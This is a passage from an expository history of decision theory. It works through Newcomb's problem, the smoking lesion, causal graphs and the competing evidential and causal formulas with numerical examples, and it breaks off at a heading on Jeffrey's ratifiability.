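# Causal structure and choice in decision theory, from causal decision theory to updateless decision theory

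## Background: acts, states, causes and Newcomb's problem (1954–1974)

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. In most versions, the agent scores each option by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses an option with the highest score. The versions differ in which probabilities they use. Some acts make a good outcome more probable by helping to cause it, while others are only signs that the outcome is coming or has already happened. Causal decision theory is the view that an option's value depends on what choosing it would bring about. Evidential decision theory is the view that an option's value is how good the news would be that the agent had chosen it. Acausal decision theories, most of which date from after 2000, also take into account things that a choice does not cause but is linked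 to by logic or an earlier plan, such as a prediction somebody has already made.

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes that decision theorists of every school still use to test their theories. The puzzle grew out of two older frameworks, Leonard Savage's and Richard Jeffrey's.

### Savage's states and Jeffrey's conditional probabilities

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition, 1972), the statistician Savage defined a *state* as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the choice. If the question is which eggs in a dozen are rotten, there are 2¹², or 4,096, states. An act and a state together determine an outcome. The agent has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Savage took credences to be personal, so two reasonable people with the same evidence may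 hold different ones.

Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and it need not be proportional to money. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, imagines somebody stranded on a cold night who needs exactly one dollar for the bus. A stranger offers either a dollar or a coin flip that pays $2.02 or nothing. The flip is worth $1.01 on average, but if nothing has utility 0, one dollar has utility 100 and $2.02 has utility 102, the flip has an expected utility of 51, compared with 100 for the sure dollar.

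Savage's score for an act A is its expected utility:

EU(A) = sum over states S of P(S) · u(A and S)

Say you have credence 0.3 in rain. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day has utility −1, getting soaked has utility −10, and the other two combinations have utility 0. Taking the umbrella scores −0.7 and leaving it scores −3. Because the weights P(S) are the same for both acts, an act that has a better outcome than another in every state has the higher score whatever the credences are. This is known as the dominance principle.

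That sounds harmless, but it can go badly wrong. Schwarz, in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam and draws up this table of utilities:

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Dominance doesn't justify closing the book, even though not studying is better in both columns, because which column she ends up in depends on whether she studies. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't, so no single probability for "will pass" is right for both rows.

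Savage's scheme can handle the exam if the student redefines the states so that her acts don't affect which one holds. Suppose she has credence 0.2 that she would pass either way, 0.7 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 that she would fail either way. Which of these is true depends on the exam and her own abilities, and studying does not change it. Studying now scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Skyrms (1990) remarks in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Savage's theory gives the right answers if one picks states outside the causal influence of the acts. But the formula does not help one pick them, so anyone using it must already know what the acts influence.

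Jeffrey, a philosopher, removed that requirement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He let the probabilities vary with the act:

V(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(O given A) · u(O)

Here P(O given A) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(O and A) divided by P(A), and an outcome must include everything the agent cares about. The student can keep her original table and put 0.9 and 0.1 in the top row and 0.2 and 0.8 in the bottom row. She gets 0.1 and −0.6 again, and any other way of dividing up the possibilities would give the same two numbers.

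V is the evidential formula, although nobody used that name in 1965. In Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision*, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and it sits in the same preference ranking as propositions the agent can't affect, such as sunshine tomorrow. The agent ranks an act by how welcome its truth would be. Causal notions play no part, which many philosophers counted as a gain because they trusted conditional probability much more than causation. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a comparison of the two frameworks on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Savage's scheme for forcing agents to rank clearly impossible acts. Savage counts any assignment of outcomes to states as an act, so agents must rank even one that leaves them drenched on a dry day.

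### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the case in which the two ways of calculating conflict. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick heard about it at a party from a mutual friend, the mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick discussed it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

Two boxes stand in front of you. Box 1 holds $1,000, and box 2 holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box 2. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including yours, has already predicted what you will do. If it predicted that you would take only box 2, it put the million there. If it predicted that you would take both or decide by tossing a coin, it left box 2 empty. You know all this when you choose.

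| | It predicted one box | It predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is dominance. Whether or not the money is in box 2, taking both boxes (the bottom row) gets you $1,000 more. Schwarz develops the argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside box 2 and will signal which choice is better for you. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so you already know her advice and have no reason to wait for it.

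The argument for taking one box is expected utility with Jeffrey's conditional probabilities. Nozick gave no figure for the being's accuracy, only that you have enormous confidence in it. Take 99%, and let utility equal dollars:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The two arguments conflict even if the predictor is much less accurate than that. If the predictor's accuracy is p, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. Taking one box therefore has the higher expected value when p is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. In general, if the large prize is M and the small one is K, the threshold is 1/2 + K/(2M).

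In this calculation, "99% accurate" means that, among people who take one box, the being predicted one box 99% of the time. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, report a warning by the philosopher Isaac Levi that a track record might instead give the converse, the share of people who took one box among those predicted to do so. The two figures can differ widely. Suppose that 90% of each kind of prediction come true, but that the being predicts one box for only one person in a hundred. Then of every 1,000 people, 108 take one box, and only 9 of those, or one in twelve, find the million. The standard problem stipulates the first reading, and everything below uses it.

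Schmidtz and Wright also show how much hangs on the choice of columns. Replace "it predicted one box" and "it predicted both boxes" with "it is right" and "it is wrong":

| | It is right | It is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates the other. If you have credence 0.99 in "it is right" whatever you do, Savage's own formula gives 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. Savage's scheme can therefore recommend either act, depending on which states count as independent of the acts. "Independent" can mean causally independent or uncorrelated, and the two usually coincide. Here they don't. The prediction is causally independent of your choice, because it has already been made, but the two are strongly correlated. "It is right" is uncorrelated with your choice but causally depends on it, because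 once the prediction is fixed, your choice determines whether the being was right. According to Schwarz, requiring uncorrelated states leads to evidential decision theory, and requiring causally independent states leads to causal decision theory.

Nozick had considered the rule that one may use dominance only where the states are uncorrelated with the acts, and otherwise should use conditional probabilities. He rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards the scholarly life; T had neither. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he has the gene. But becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die in his thirties, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called that reasoning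 "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career doesn't affect who his father is, only what he should believe about it. Nozick concluded that whether one may use dominance depends on whether the act *influences* the state. By that test, one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Nozick acknowledged that the analogy with the disease case does not settle Newcomb's problem. The disease case is clear, but whatever makes Newcomb's problem unclear might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who argues from a parallel case must therefore explain why the hard case feels hard, and the explanation must not itself give a reason for treating the two cases differently. Nozick applied the same requirement to people who say that Newcomb's problem is just like one in which you choose first and the being watches.

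That exchange appeared in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American* in which Nozick answered readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters, 89 were for taking one box and 37 for taking both. Another 13 called the set-up impossible or inconsistent, four denied that such a predictor could exist, and five proposed to cheat. Many of the people who wrote in favor of one box misread the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. People who take both boxes because of that argument expect to get $1,000 and think that is the best they can do. William Riker, a political scientist, suggested that the two camps differed only in their utilities for money. Nozick replied that two people could agree on every ordinary gamble and still disagree about which boxes to take.

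### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from direct causes to effects. Drawing one makes it easier to distinguish influence without correlation from correlation without influence.

Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings storms, so the graph has two arrows, pressure → needle and pressure → storm. No arrow joins the needle and the storm, because neither causes the other. They are still correlated because pressure is their *common cause*, a factor that causes both. Pressure also *screens off* the needle from the storm, which means that once you know the pressure, looking at the needle no longer changes the probability of a storm.

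Suppose you find the needle low. You should raise your credence in low pressure, and with it your credence in a storm. This is *conditioning*, in which you treat the needle's position as an observed fact and update your beliefs, including those about its causes. If you pushed the needle down with your finger, you have learned nothing about the weather. This is an *intervention*, written do(needle low). Setting the needle from outside cuts the arrow from pressure to needle and leaves your beliefs about the pressure unchanged. P(storm given needle low) is therefore high, while P(storm given do(needle low)) is just P(storm). The two probabilities are equal when an act causes the outcome and shares no common cause with it, so the distinction doesn't matter when you decide whether to take an umbrella.

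Three cases on which decision theorists have spent most of their effort have the barometer's shape:

| Case | Common cause | Act | What the act is a sign of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | a gene | smoking | cancer |
| Newcomb's problem | your state of mind before the prediction | taking one box | a million in box 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a twin | the psychology you share | cooperating | the twin's cooperating |

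The smoking lesion problem comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher. In the late 1950s, he urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that smoking is harmless and that one gene both inclines its carriers to smoke and gives them cancer. Fisher was wrong about cigarettes, but Brian Skyrms took up his hypothesis in 1980, and philosophers still use it as a thought experiment. Its causal graph is gene → smoking and gene → cancer.

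Jeffrey worked through the example with numbers. In his version, 30% of smokers deciding whether to quit have the bad gene. With the gene, the chance of continuing to smoke is 0.9 and the chance of cancer is 0.2; without it, the chances are 0.5 and 0.01. The probability of cancer is therefore 0.0575/0.62, or about 0.093, among those who continue, and 0.0095/0.38, or 0.025, among those who quit. It is nearly four times as high among those who continue, even though smoking doesn't cause cancer in this example, because continuing raises your credence that you have the gene from 0.30 to about 0.44, and quitting lowers it to about 0.08. If an intervention determined whether you smoked, that credence would stay at 0.30, and the probability of cancer would be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067 whether you smoked or not.

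With Jeffrey's utilities and the conditional figures, continuing to smoke scores 1.8 units below quitting. But if you knew which gene you had, continuing would score 4.2 units above quitting with the bad gene and 4.96 above with the good one, because the gene screens off smoking from cancer, so only the pleasure of smoking affects the comparison.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from your earlier state of mind to your choice and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box 2. Your winnings depend on both the contents and the choice, but no arrow runs from the choice to the contents. Some of Gardner's correspondents wanted to add one by letting the choice cause the earlier prediction, and hardly anybody would then defend taking both boxes. Schmidtz and Wright take both boxes when they are sure that the arrow is missing, but would take one if they could not rule it out.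 This is sensible even when the doubt is quite small, because of the stakes. If the arrow exists and your choice fully controls the prediction, taking one box gains you $999,000; if the arrow doesn't exist, taking one box costs you $1,000. The break-even credence in the arrow is therefore one in a thousand. So the puzzle clearly divides the two theories only for someone who is almost certain that the choice doesn't influence what is in the box.

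The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does. Suppose the other player is your psychological twin, who thinks as you do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1979) observed that each twin then faces a Newcomb problem. The payoffs are Newcomb's with M = 2 and K = 1, so the cutoff 1/2 + K/2M is 0.75, and cooperating has the higher value on the evidential formula only if you are more than 75% confident that your twin will do what you do. At 99%, cooperating is worth 1.98 and defecting 1.02. Under an intervention, your credence c that the twin cooperates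 stays the same whichever act you set. Cooperating is then worth 2c and defecting 2c + 1, so defecting is better by 1 however alike you and your twin are.

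## 1976–1999: causal decision theory and its formulas

Nozick's test determines when you may use the dominance principle, but in most decisions no act dominates. The student with an exam needs a score for each option that reflects how studying would affect her chances. Several philosophers looked for a formula for such scores in the 1970s. Robert Stalnaker suggested one to David Lewis in a 1972 letter, and Wolfgang Spohn had another causal theory by 1976. Stalnaker's suggestion and the theories of Lewis, Skyrms, Gibbard and Harper, Howard Sobel and James Joyce all favor taking both boxes. They differ mainly in where they put the causal information.

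### The probability of a conditional

Stalnaker's idea was to replace Jeffrey's P(O given A) with the probability of a conditional, "if I did A, O would result". He had already proposed an account of when such conditionals are true, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes: look at the possible world most like the actual one in which you do A, and see whether O holds there. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, developed the idea. They began from the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she did it. Their score is

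U(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(if I did A, O would result) · u(O)

The probability of a conditional here differs from a conditional probability because the act counts as an intervention, like pushing the barometer's needle down, rather than as an observation. Gibbard and Harper kept Jeffrey's V, which measures an act's value as news, alongside U, which measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

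In Newcomb's problem, the million is already in place or it isn't, so "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both, the million would be there" are either both true or both false. Gibbard and Harper defined a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts when the two corresponding conditionals agree in truth value in this way. Both conditionals about the million therefore have the same probability, q. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets the utilities of $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 at 0, 10, 100 and 101. Taking one box then has an expected utility of 100q, and taking both has an expected utility of 101q + 10(1 − q), so taking both is better by 10 − 9q, which is at least 1.

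The formula also works with the table that made Savage's formula favor one box, whose columns are "it is right" and "it is wrong". If you took one box, the being would be right with probability q, the probability that it had predicted one box. If you took both, it would be right with probability 1 − q. In dollars, taking one box scores 1,000,000q and taking both scores 1,000(1 − q) + 1,001,000q, as in the original table.

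The formula can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you decline the bet, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed. In that case, neither "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" nor "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" is true. Both get probability zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero and rates taking it as no worse than declining it, even though taking it guarantees a loss of at least $99.

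### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis (1981) moved the causal information out of the probabilities and into the states. A *dependency hypothesis* is a full specification of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on your options. With C for credence and K for a dependency hypothesis, his formula is

U(A) = sum over K of C(K) · V(A and K)

Here V(A and K) is the value of doing A if K is true. The weights C(K) are unconditional, so supposing a different act doesn't change them.

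Newcomb's problem requires only two hypotheses: that box 2 holds the million whatever you take, and that it is empty whatever you take. Let q be your credence in the first, and let utility equal dollars again.

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes gains $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. If you think the predictor is 99% reliable and that you are equally likely to take one box or both, q is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, and the scores are 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both. Once you are sure you will take both, q drops to 0.01 and the scores to 10,000 and 11,000, but the difference is still $1,000. In some other problems, such as Death in Damascus, the ranking reverses as you make up your mind.

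Unconditional weights work only with the right states. If you divided the possibilities by how much money you end up with, each state would fix the payoff, so every act, including burning the money, would get the same score. Dependency hypotheses avoid this because each one specifies what you would get from each act, so the payoff still depends on what you do. They can also specify chances, so they can handle the coin bet. If you took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half, so the bet scores −99.5.

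Skyrms (1980) wanted to do without conditionals of the form "if I did A", because he thought them ambiguous. His K's are full specifications of the factors that are outside the agent's influence and bear on the outcome. Within each K, he used ordinary conditional probabilities for the factors C that the agent may influence:

U(A) = sum over K of P(K) · [sum over C of P(C given K and A) · u(C and K and A)]

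In Jeffrey's smoking example, K is whether the person has the gene. Skyrms conditions on the act only after fixing this common cause, which removes the misleading correlation between smoking and cancer. The probability of cancer is then the same for smoking and quitting, as it was under an intervention.

### Supposing that you act

Sobel used whole possible worlds as his states, with a conditional for each of the form "if you did A, then this world might, with a certain chance, be actual." Joyce generalized the approach in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). He treated supposing an act as an operation on the agent's credences that gives how likely each world would be if the act were performed.

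There are two ways to suppose that something is true. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates them with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. In conditioning, you add the hypothesis to what you believe and conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using the weapons. In Joyce's causal supposition, you ask what would have happened had the German program succeeded and conclude that Hitler would probably have used them.

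The usual way to carry out a causal supposition is *imaging*, in which each world where you don't do A hands its probability to the nearby worlds where you do. Take the agent with q = 0.5 and suppose that she takes one box:

| World | Credence now | Conditioned on one box | Imaged on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, box 2 empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
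| Both boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, box 2 empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning deletes the last two rows and scales up the first two. Imaging moves the third row's probability into the first and the fourth's into the second, because the nearest world in which she takes one box has the same contents in box 2. As Fusco (2023) notes, imaging on an act leaves the credence in causally independent states unchanged. Joyce scores an act by averaging the values of the worlds, weighted by the imaged credences, which gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both.

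Joyce also proved a *representation theorem*. Such theorems show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity, then there are probabilities and utilities whose expected values rank the options exactly as the agent does. Jeffrey had one for the evidential formula, and Brad Armendt produced one for the causal formula in the 1980s. His stated reason was to put causal decision theory on an equal footing with competitors that already had such foundations. Joyce's theorem yields either theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities, so it can't favor one over the other. It also doesn't show that the probabilities are the agent's real credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a confused bettor who prefers bets as if heads had a 60% chance, although past tosses have led him to believe the chance is 40%.

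### Where the versions part

Lewis hoped to show that causal decision theorists did not seriously disagree with each other. He called their differences about dependency hypotheses small compared with their agreement on the formula. Gallow proves much of this. If there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to, and outcomes include everything the agent cares about, the formulas give the same numbers. If there are only facts about the chances, Gibbard and Harper's formula fails, as it did with the coin, but the other four still agree under mild conditions. One condition is that the agent has no information that bypasses the present chances, such as a reliable report from the future that a fair coin will land heads.

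Joyce doubted that there are always facts even about the chances. Suppose you had one more child than you will ever have. Joyce thought that nothing in the actual world determines the chance that she would become a dentist. His theory requires only that an imaged credence lie between bounds set by whatever chances are determined, so it gives an answer where a strict reading of Lewis's theory gives none. Lewis had foreseen that his approach and Sobel's might differ on this point, but he chose not to address the question unless it arose.

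Armendt thought the versions were alike in spirit but that their differences were philosophically significant. In *Letters From Long Ago*, which recounts a discussion with Lewis and Sobel in the early 1980s, Rabinowicz thinks Lewis was too willing to play down these differences. They are probably right about cases involving chances. But the differences don't matter in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box are settled and all the versions recommend taking both boxes, so an objection to that recommendation applies to all of them.

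### Backtracking

Suppose that the predictor is never wrong, and that you have taken both boxes and left with $1,000. Gallow points out that two contrary remarks can each sound true:

- If you had taken one box, the being would have predicted it, so you would have got a million.
- If you had taken one box, the being would still have predicted both, so you would have got nothing.

The first is a *backtracking counterfactual*, in which the past would have been different if the present act had been different. The second holds fixed everything except your choice and what it influences.

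Causal decision theory has to use the second kind. If Gibbard and Harper's formula used the first kind, and the predictor were right 99% of the time, the probability of "if I took one box, I would get a million" would be 0.99. Each option would then get the same score as it does under Jeffrey's evidential formula.

Gibbard and Harper's formula excludes backtracking readings of conditionals, although such readings are good English. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a defense of taking one box, borrows the example of a man who is obsessive about his eight hours of sleep, and allows that he can truly say that if he had got up at six rather than eight, he would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. But the paper concedes that Gibbard and Harper can simply stipulate which reading their formula uses. The important question is which reading an agent should act on.

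Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives an example that supports causal decision theory. You are standing on a high roof with no safety net below. He says that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net. Neither remark seems false, but yours is obviously no reason to jump.

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended taking one box. When we judge which worlds are most like ours, we can give priority to keeping the past as it was or to keeping the predictor right. On the second, backtracking standard, you would get $1 million if you took one box and $1,000 if you took both, so you should take one. One reason to use this standard as a guide is that, whatever you choose, you are nearly certain to end up in a world where the predictor was right, whereas the causal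 theorist's comparison always includes a world where it was wrong.

Causal theorists reply that this certainty concerns which world you are in, and your choice can't move you from a world with an empty box to one with a full box. Backtracking on the roof has the same fault. I don't think the roof case settles the matter, because up there you can see that there is no net, whereas box 2 is closed and your choice is the best evidence you have about what is in it. To extend the argument to the boxes, the causal theorist must add that you should hold fixed whatever you can't influence even when you don't know what it is, which one-boxers deny. Horgan later gave a less partisan diagnosis in *Essays on Paradoxes*, tracing the problem to standards within the ordinary concept of practical rationality that can conflict with one another.

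The philosopher John Martin Fischer argued that someone who takes both boxes can grant the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, calls the argument ingenious but unsuccessful.

Dorst argues that Gibbard and Harper's own theory commits them to backtracking. If you are 99% confident in the predictor, you must think that it is right in most of the possible worlds near this one, so in the nearest world where you take one box, it predicted one box. If the predictor is right in all nearby worlds, then with Dorst's utilities taking one box scores 100 and taking both scores 10. The weak step is the use of "nearest", because a causal theorist measures nearness by how well a world's past matches ours up to the moment of choice. The nearest world in which you choose differently is then one where the predictor made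 the same prediction and got it wrong. You can believe that the predictor almost never errs and still hold that it would have erred if you had chosen differently.

### Causation or counterfactual dependence?

If the formulas depend on what would happen if the agent took each action, "causal" may be the wrong name for them. Brian Hedden (2023) argued that counterfactual dependence should be the basic notion, and that "counterfactual decision theory" differs from causal decision theory and is better.

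In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken and don't care how. Somebody else's rock is already on its way and will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the first rock aside and break the window, but throwing takes some effort. Throwing would *cause* the result you want, but the window will break anyway, so you should save yourself the effort. Hedden acknowledged that every existing version of causal decision theory gives this verdict, but he objected that it doesn't fit the theory's slogan about choosing acts that cause good results.

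In a second case, you have an hour before dinner, and you care only about whether you take a walk and whether dessert, which is already made, is cake or jello. Walking doesn't cause you to walk, so Hedden suspected that a properly causal theory would ignore the value of walking. A theory based on counterfactual dependence would count it, because if you walked, you would walk. His third case, a bet on whether the past and the laws of nature entail your choice, is an example of the problems determinism raises for causal decision theory.

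Gallow answers the first case by distinguishing two relations that "cause" covers. Your throw would cause the window to break, and people could blame you for it. But *whether* you throw has no influence on *whether* the window breaks, and influence is the relation causal decision theorists have mostly had in mind. For the second case, he calculates the value of each act. Suppose walking with cake is worth 4, walking with jello 2, staying home with cake 2 and staying home with jello 0, with even odds on dessert. By Lewis's formula, walking scores 3 and staying home scores 1, because V(A and K) includes the value of the act itself.

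I think Gallow is right on substance. Hedden's preferred formula is Gibbard and Harper's, and his fallback for chancy cases is close to Joyce's, so the dispute is about little except the name. But Hedden is right about the slogan "what choosing it would bring about", which has to mean the difference your choice makes plus whatever you value in the act itself. Someone who puts counterfactuals first must still say which ones count, as Dorst's example of a trip to the zoo shows. If you go today, it was true a year ago that you would go in a year, and if you stay home, it wasn't. Nothing you do today causes anything last year, so this dependence is counterfactual but not causal.

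### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The most common complaint about causal decision theory is much simpler than any of this. People who take one box get rich and people who take both don't. Lewis gave the taunt its name in his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?". Laid out as an argument, it runs:

1. People who take one box almost always leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both almost always leave with $1,000.
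2. Both groups want only money, and both know premise 1.
3. If two groups face the same problem with the same aim, and one choice predictably does much better by that aim, it is the rational choice.
4. Therefore it is rational to take one box.

Nobody disputes the first two premises. Lewis's answer is that the predictor rewards irrationality: it put the million in front of people it expected to choose badly. The third premise then fails, because the groups did not face the same problem. Imagine 1,000 people of each kind and a predictor who is right about 99% of them:

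| | Million in box 2 | Box 2 empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Took both boxes | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Taking one box looks far better if you compare the averages in the last column. But among people who had the same thing in box 2, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more. One-boxers have to assume that the averages are the right comparison, and so count the contents of box 2 as part of how well a way of choosing performs, while two-boxers have to assume that the contents are part of the circumstances, like the cards you are dealt. Calling one-boxers irrational doesn't support the two-boxers' assumption, since it presupposes that taking both is rational. Lewis's answer therefore blocks the argument for taking one box without giving an independent reason to take both, which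 has to come from dominance or something like it. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the usual causal dominance principle because of counterexamples, but argue for taking both on the ground that rational choice aims at actual value. In Newcomb's problem, unlike in most decisions, you know which option has the most actual value.

Making the predictor perfect doesn't change the positions much. Some people who take both boxes when the predictor is 99% accurate feel that when it is 100% accurate, the choice is just between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Sobel replied that even someone who is certain to get the million by taking one box would have done better by taking both.

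Lewis put the disagreement in terms of grammar. One-boxers go by what *will* happen (if I take one box, I will be a millionaire), and two-boxers go by what *would* happen (if I took only one, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be). *Two-boxing is irrational* uses this distinction against him, on the principle that an aim one can state only with a "would" justifies an act only if it generates an aim one can state without it. Suppose a businessman wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He believes that the rival would have made $1 million, so he has the plain aim of making more than $1 million, and that rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. Somebody who has decided to take both boxes wants to get more than he would by taking one. He believes box 2 is empty, so the plain aim this generates is to get more than nothing. But he also believes that he will get more than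 nothing if he takes one box, so this aim doesn't justify taking both. He might answer that he also has the plain aim of getting the $1,000 in box 1. A one-boxer will reply that he was supposed to want only as much money as possible. So two-boxers have to reject the principle, and I see no reason why they shouldn't, since it rules out by fiat the comparison they think matters.

One-boxers who follow evidential decision theory also have to accept an awkward result, which is that they should sometimes pay a large sum to avoid free and relevant information. Schwarz's textbook, drawing on Skyrms, gives a case in which the predictor threatens to show you what is in box 2 unless you pay £100,000. Once you had seen the contents, even the evidential formula would tell you to take both boxes, so not paying is a sign that you will take both and that box 2 is empty. If the predictor is 95% accurate,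 not paying is worth 51,000 by the evidential formula, while paying and then taking one box is worth 850,000.

The textbook also has a comparison for the taunt itself. People who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, but nobody should buy a business-class ticket in order to get rich. A passenger already knows how much money she has, though, so she learns nothing new about it from her choice of seat. The comparison holds only if this knowledge makes no difference, or if the person in front of the boxes also knows enough about herself that she learns nothing new about the prediction from her choice.

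## 1980–1986: common causes, self-knowledge and the defence of evidential decision theory

In the early 1980s, Jeffrey and another philosopher, Ellery Eells, argued that a rational person in Newcomb's problem is much like the airline passenger. In their view, she knows her own mind well enough that she learns nothing new about the prediction from her choice. If they are right, the evidential formula recommends taking both boxes, and decision theorists can get the causal verdict without a causal formula.

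### The tickle defense

The argument is easiest to follow in the smoking lesion problem. If a gene makes people smoke, it presumably does so by making them want to. A smoker who notices the craving has therefore already learned whatever she could learn about the gene from the fact that she smokes.

Jeffrey's figures for how many carriers and non-carriers continue to smoke would come about if 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers had a craving, and if 95% of people with the craving and 45% of people without it continued, whatever their genes. The probability of cancer then depends as follows on what the smoker knows about herself:

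| What she knows | Cancer if she continues | Cancer if she quits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her craving | 0.093 | 0.025 |
| She has the craving | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| She doesn't have it | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Of every 1,000 smokers, 300 carry the gene and 340 have the craving, including 270 of the carriers. Among smokers with the craving, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to continue, so 79% of those who continue and 79% of those who quit are carriers. The craving screens off smoking from the gene. A smoker who has the craving is more likely to be a carrier, but she learns this before she chooses, and quitting doesn't lower that probability. Once she knows whether she has the craving, the evidential formula no longer favours quitting. With Jeffrey's utilities, the expected utility of continuing is about 4.4 units higher than that of quitting if she has the craving and 4.9 units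 higher if she doesn't.

Vassend's *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (2022) places this "tickle" on the path from the gene to smoking in the causal graph. Conditioning on the tickle therefore removes the misleading correlation, just as conditioning on the gene would, but the smoker doesn't need a genetic test.

### Eells's metatickle

Newcomb's problem has no obvious equivalent of the craving. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name "tickle" by imagining a sensation in your left little finger that you feel exactly when the million is in the box. You could then ignore your choice as evidence about the contents. Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that even without such a sensation, a rational agent still has a *metatickle*, a proposition that describes her own beliefs and desires.

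His causal graph has an unknown factor in the agent's make-up with two arrows out of it:

- unknown factor → prediction → contents of box 2
- unknown factor → beliefs and desires → choice

(Spohn later changed this graph and used it to argue for taking one box.) Eells assumed that the factor leads a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which that act comes out best. He also assumed that she believes this. Call the factor C, the act A and the metatickle T. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps:

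1. Once T is given, the factor makes no further difference to the act, so P(A given T and C) = P(A given T and not C).
2. The agent knows T, so its probability for her is 1, and P(A given C) = P(A given not C).
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so P(C given A) = P(C given not A).
4. The act was evidence about the box only because it was evidence about C, so the probability of the million is now the same for both acts.

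The evidential formula then puts taking both boxes $1,000 ahead, as Lewis's formula does. The formula contains no causal terms, but the argument still relies on causation, because the agent must have a causal belief about how the factor works. Philosophers who distrusted causation had hoped to rely on it less than this.

The first step fails if the factor can influence the agent's decision rule as well as her beliefs and desires. Eells replied that the agent believes any such influence is insignificant compared with her training and whatever else made her rational. This is plausible for a gene that causes a craving, but less so for Newcomb's being, which could predict philosophers' choices well just by finding out which decision theory they accept. Eells could assume that the agent also knows her own decision rule, but then she can work out what she will do. The other act then has probability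 zero, so the ratio that defines a conditional probability given that act is undefined.

### Jeffrey's ratifiability

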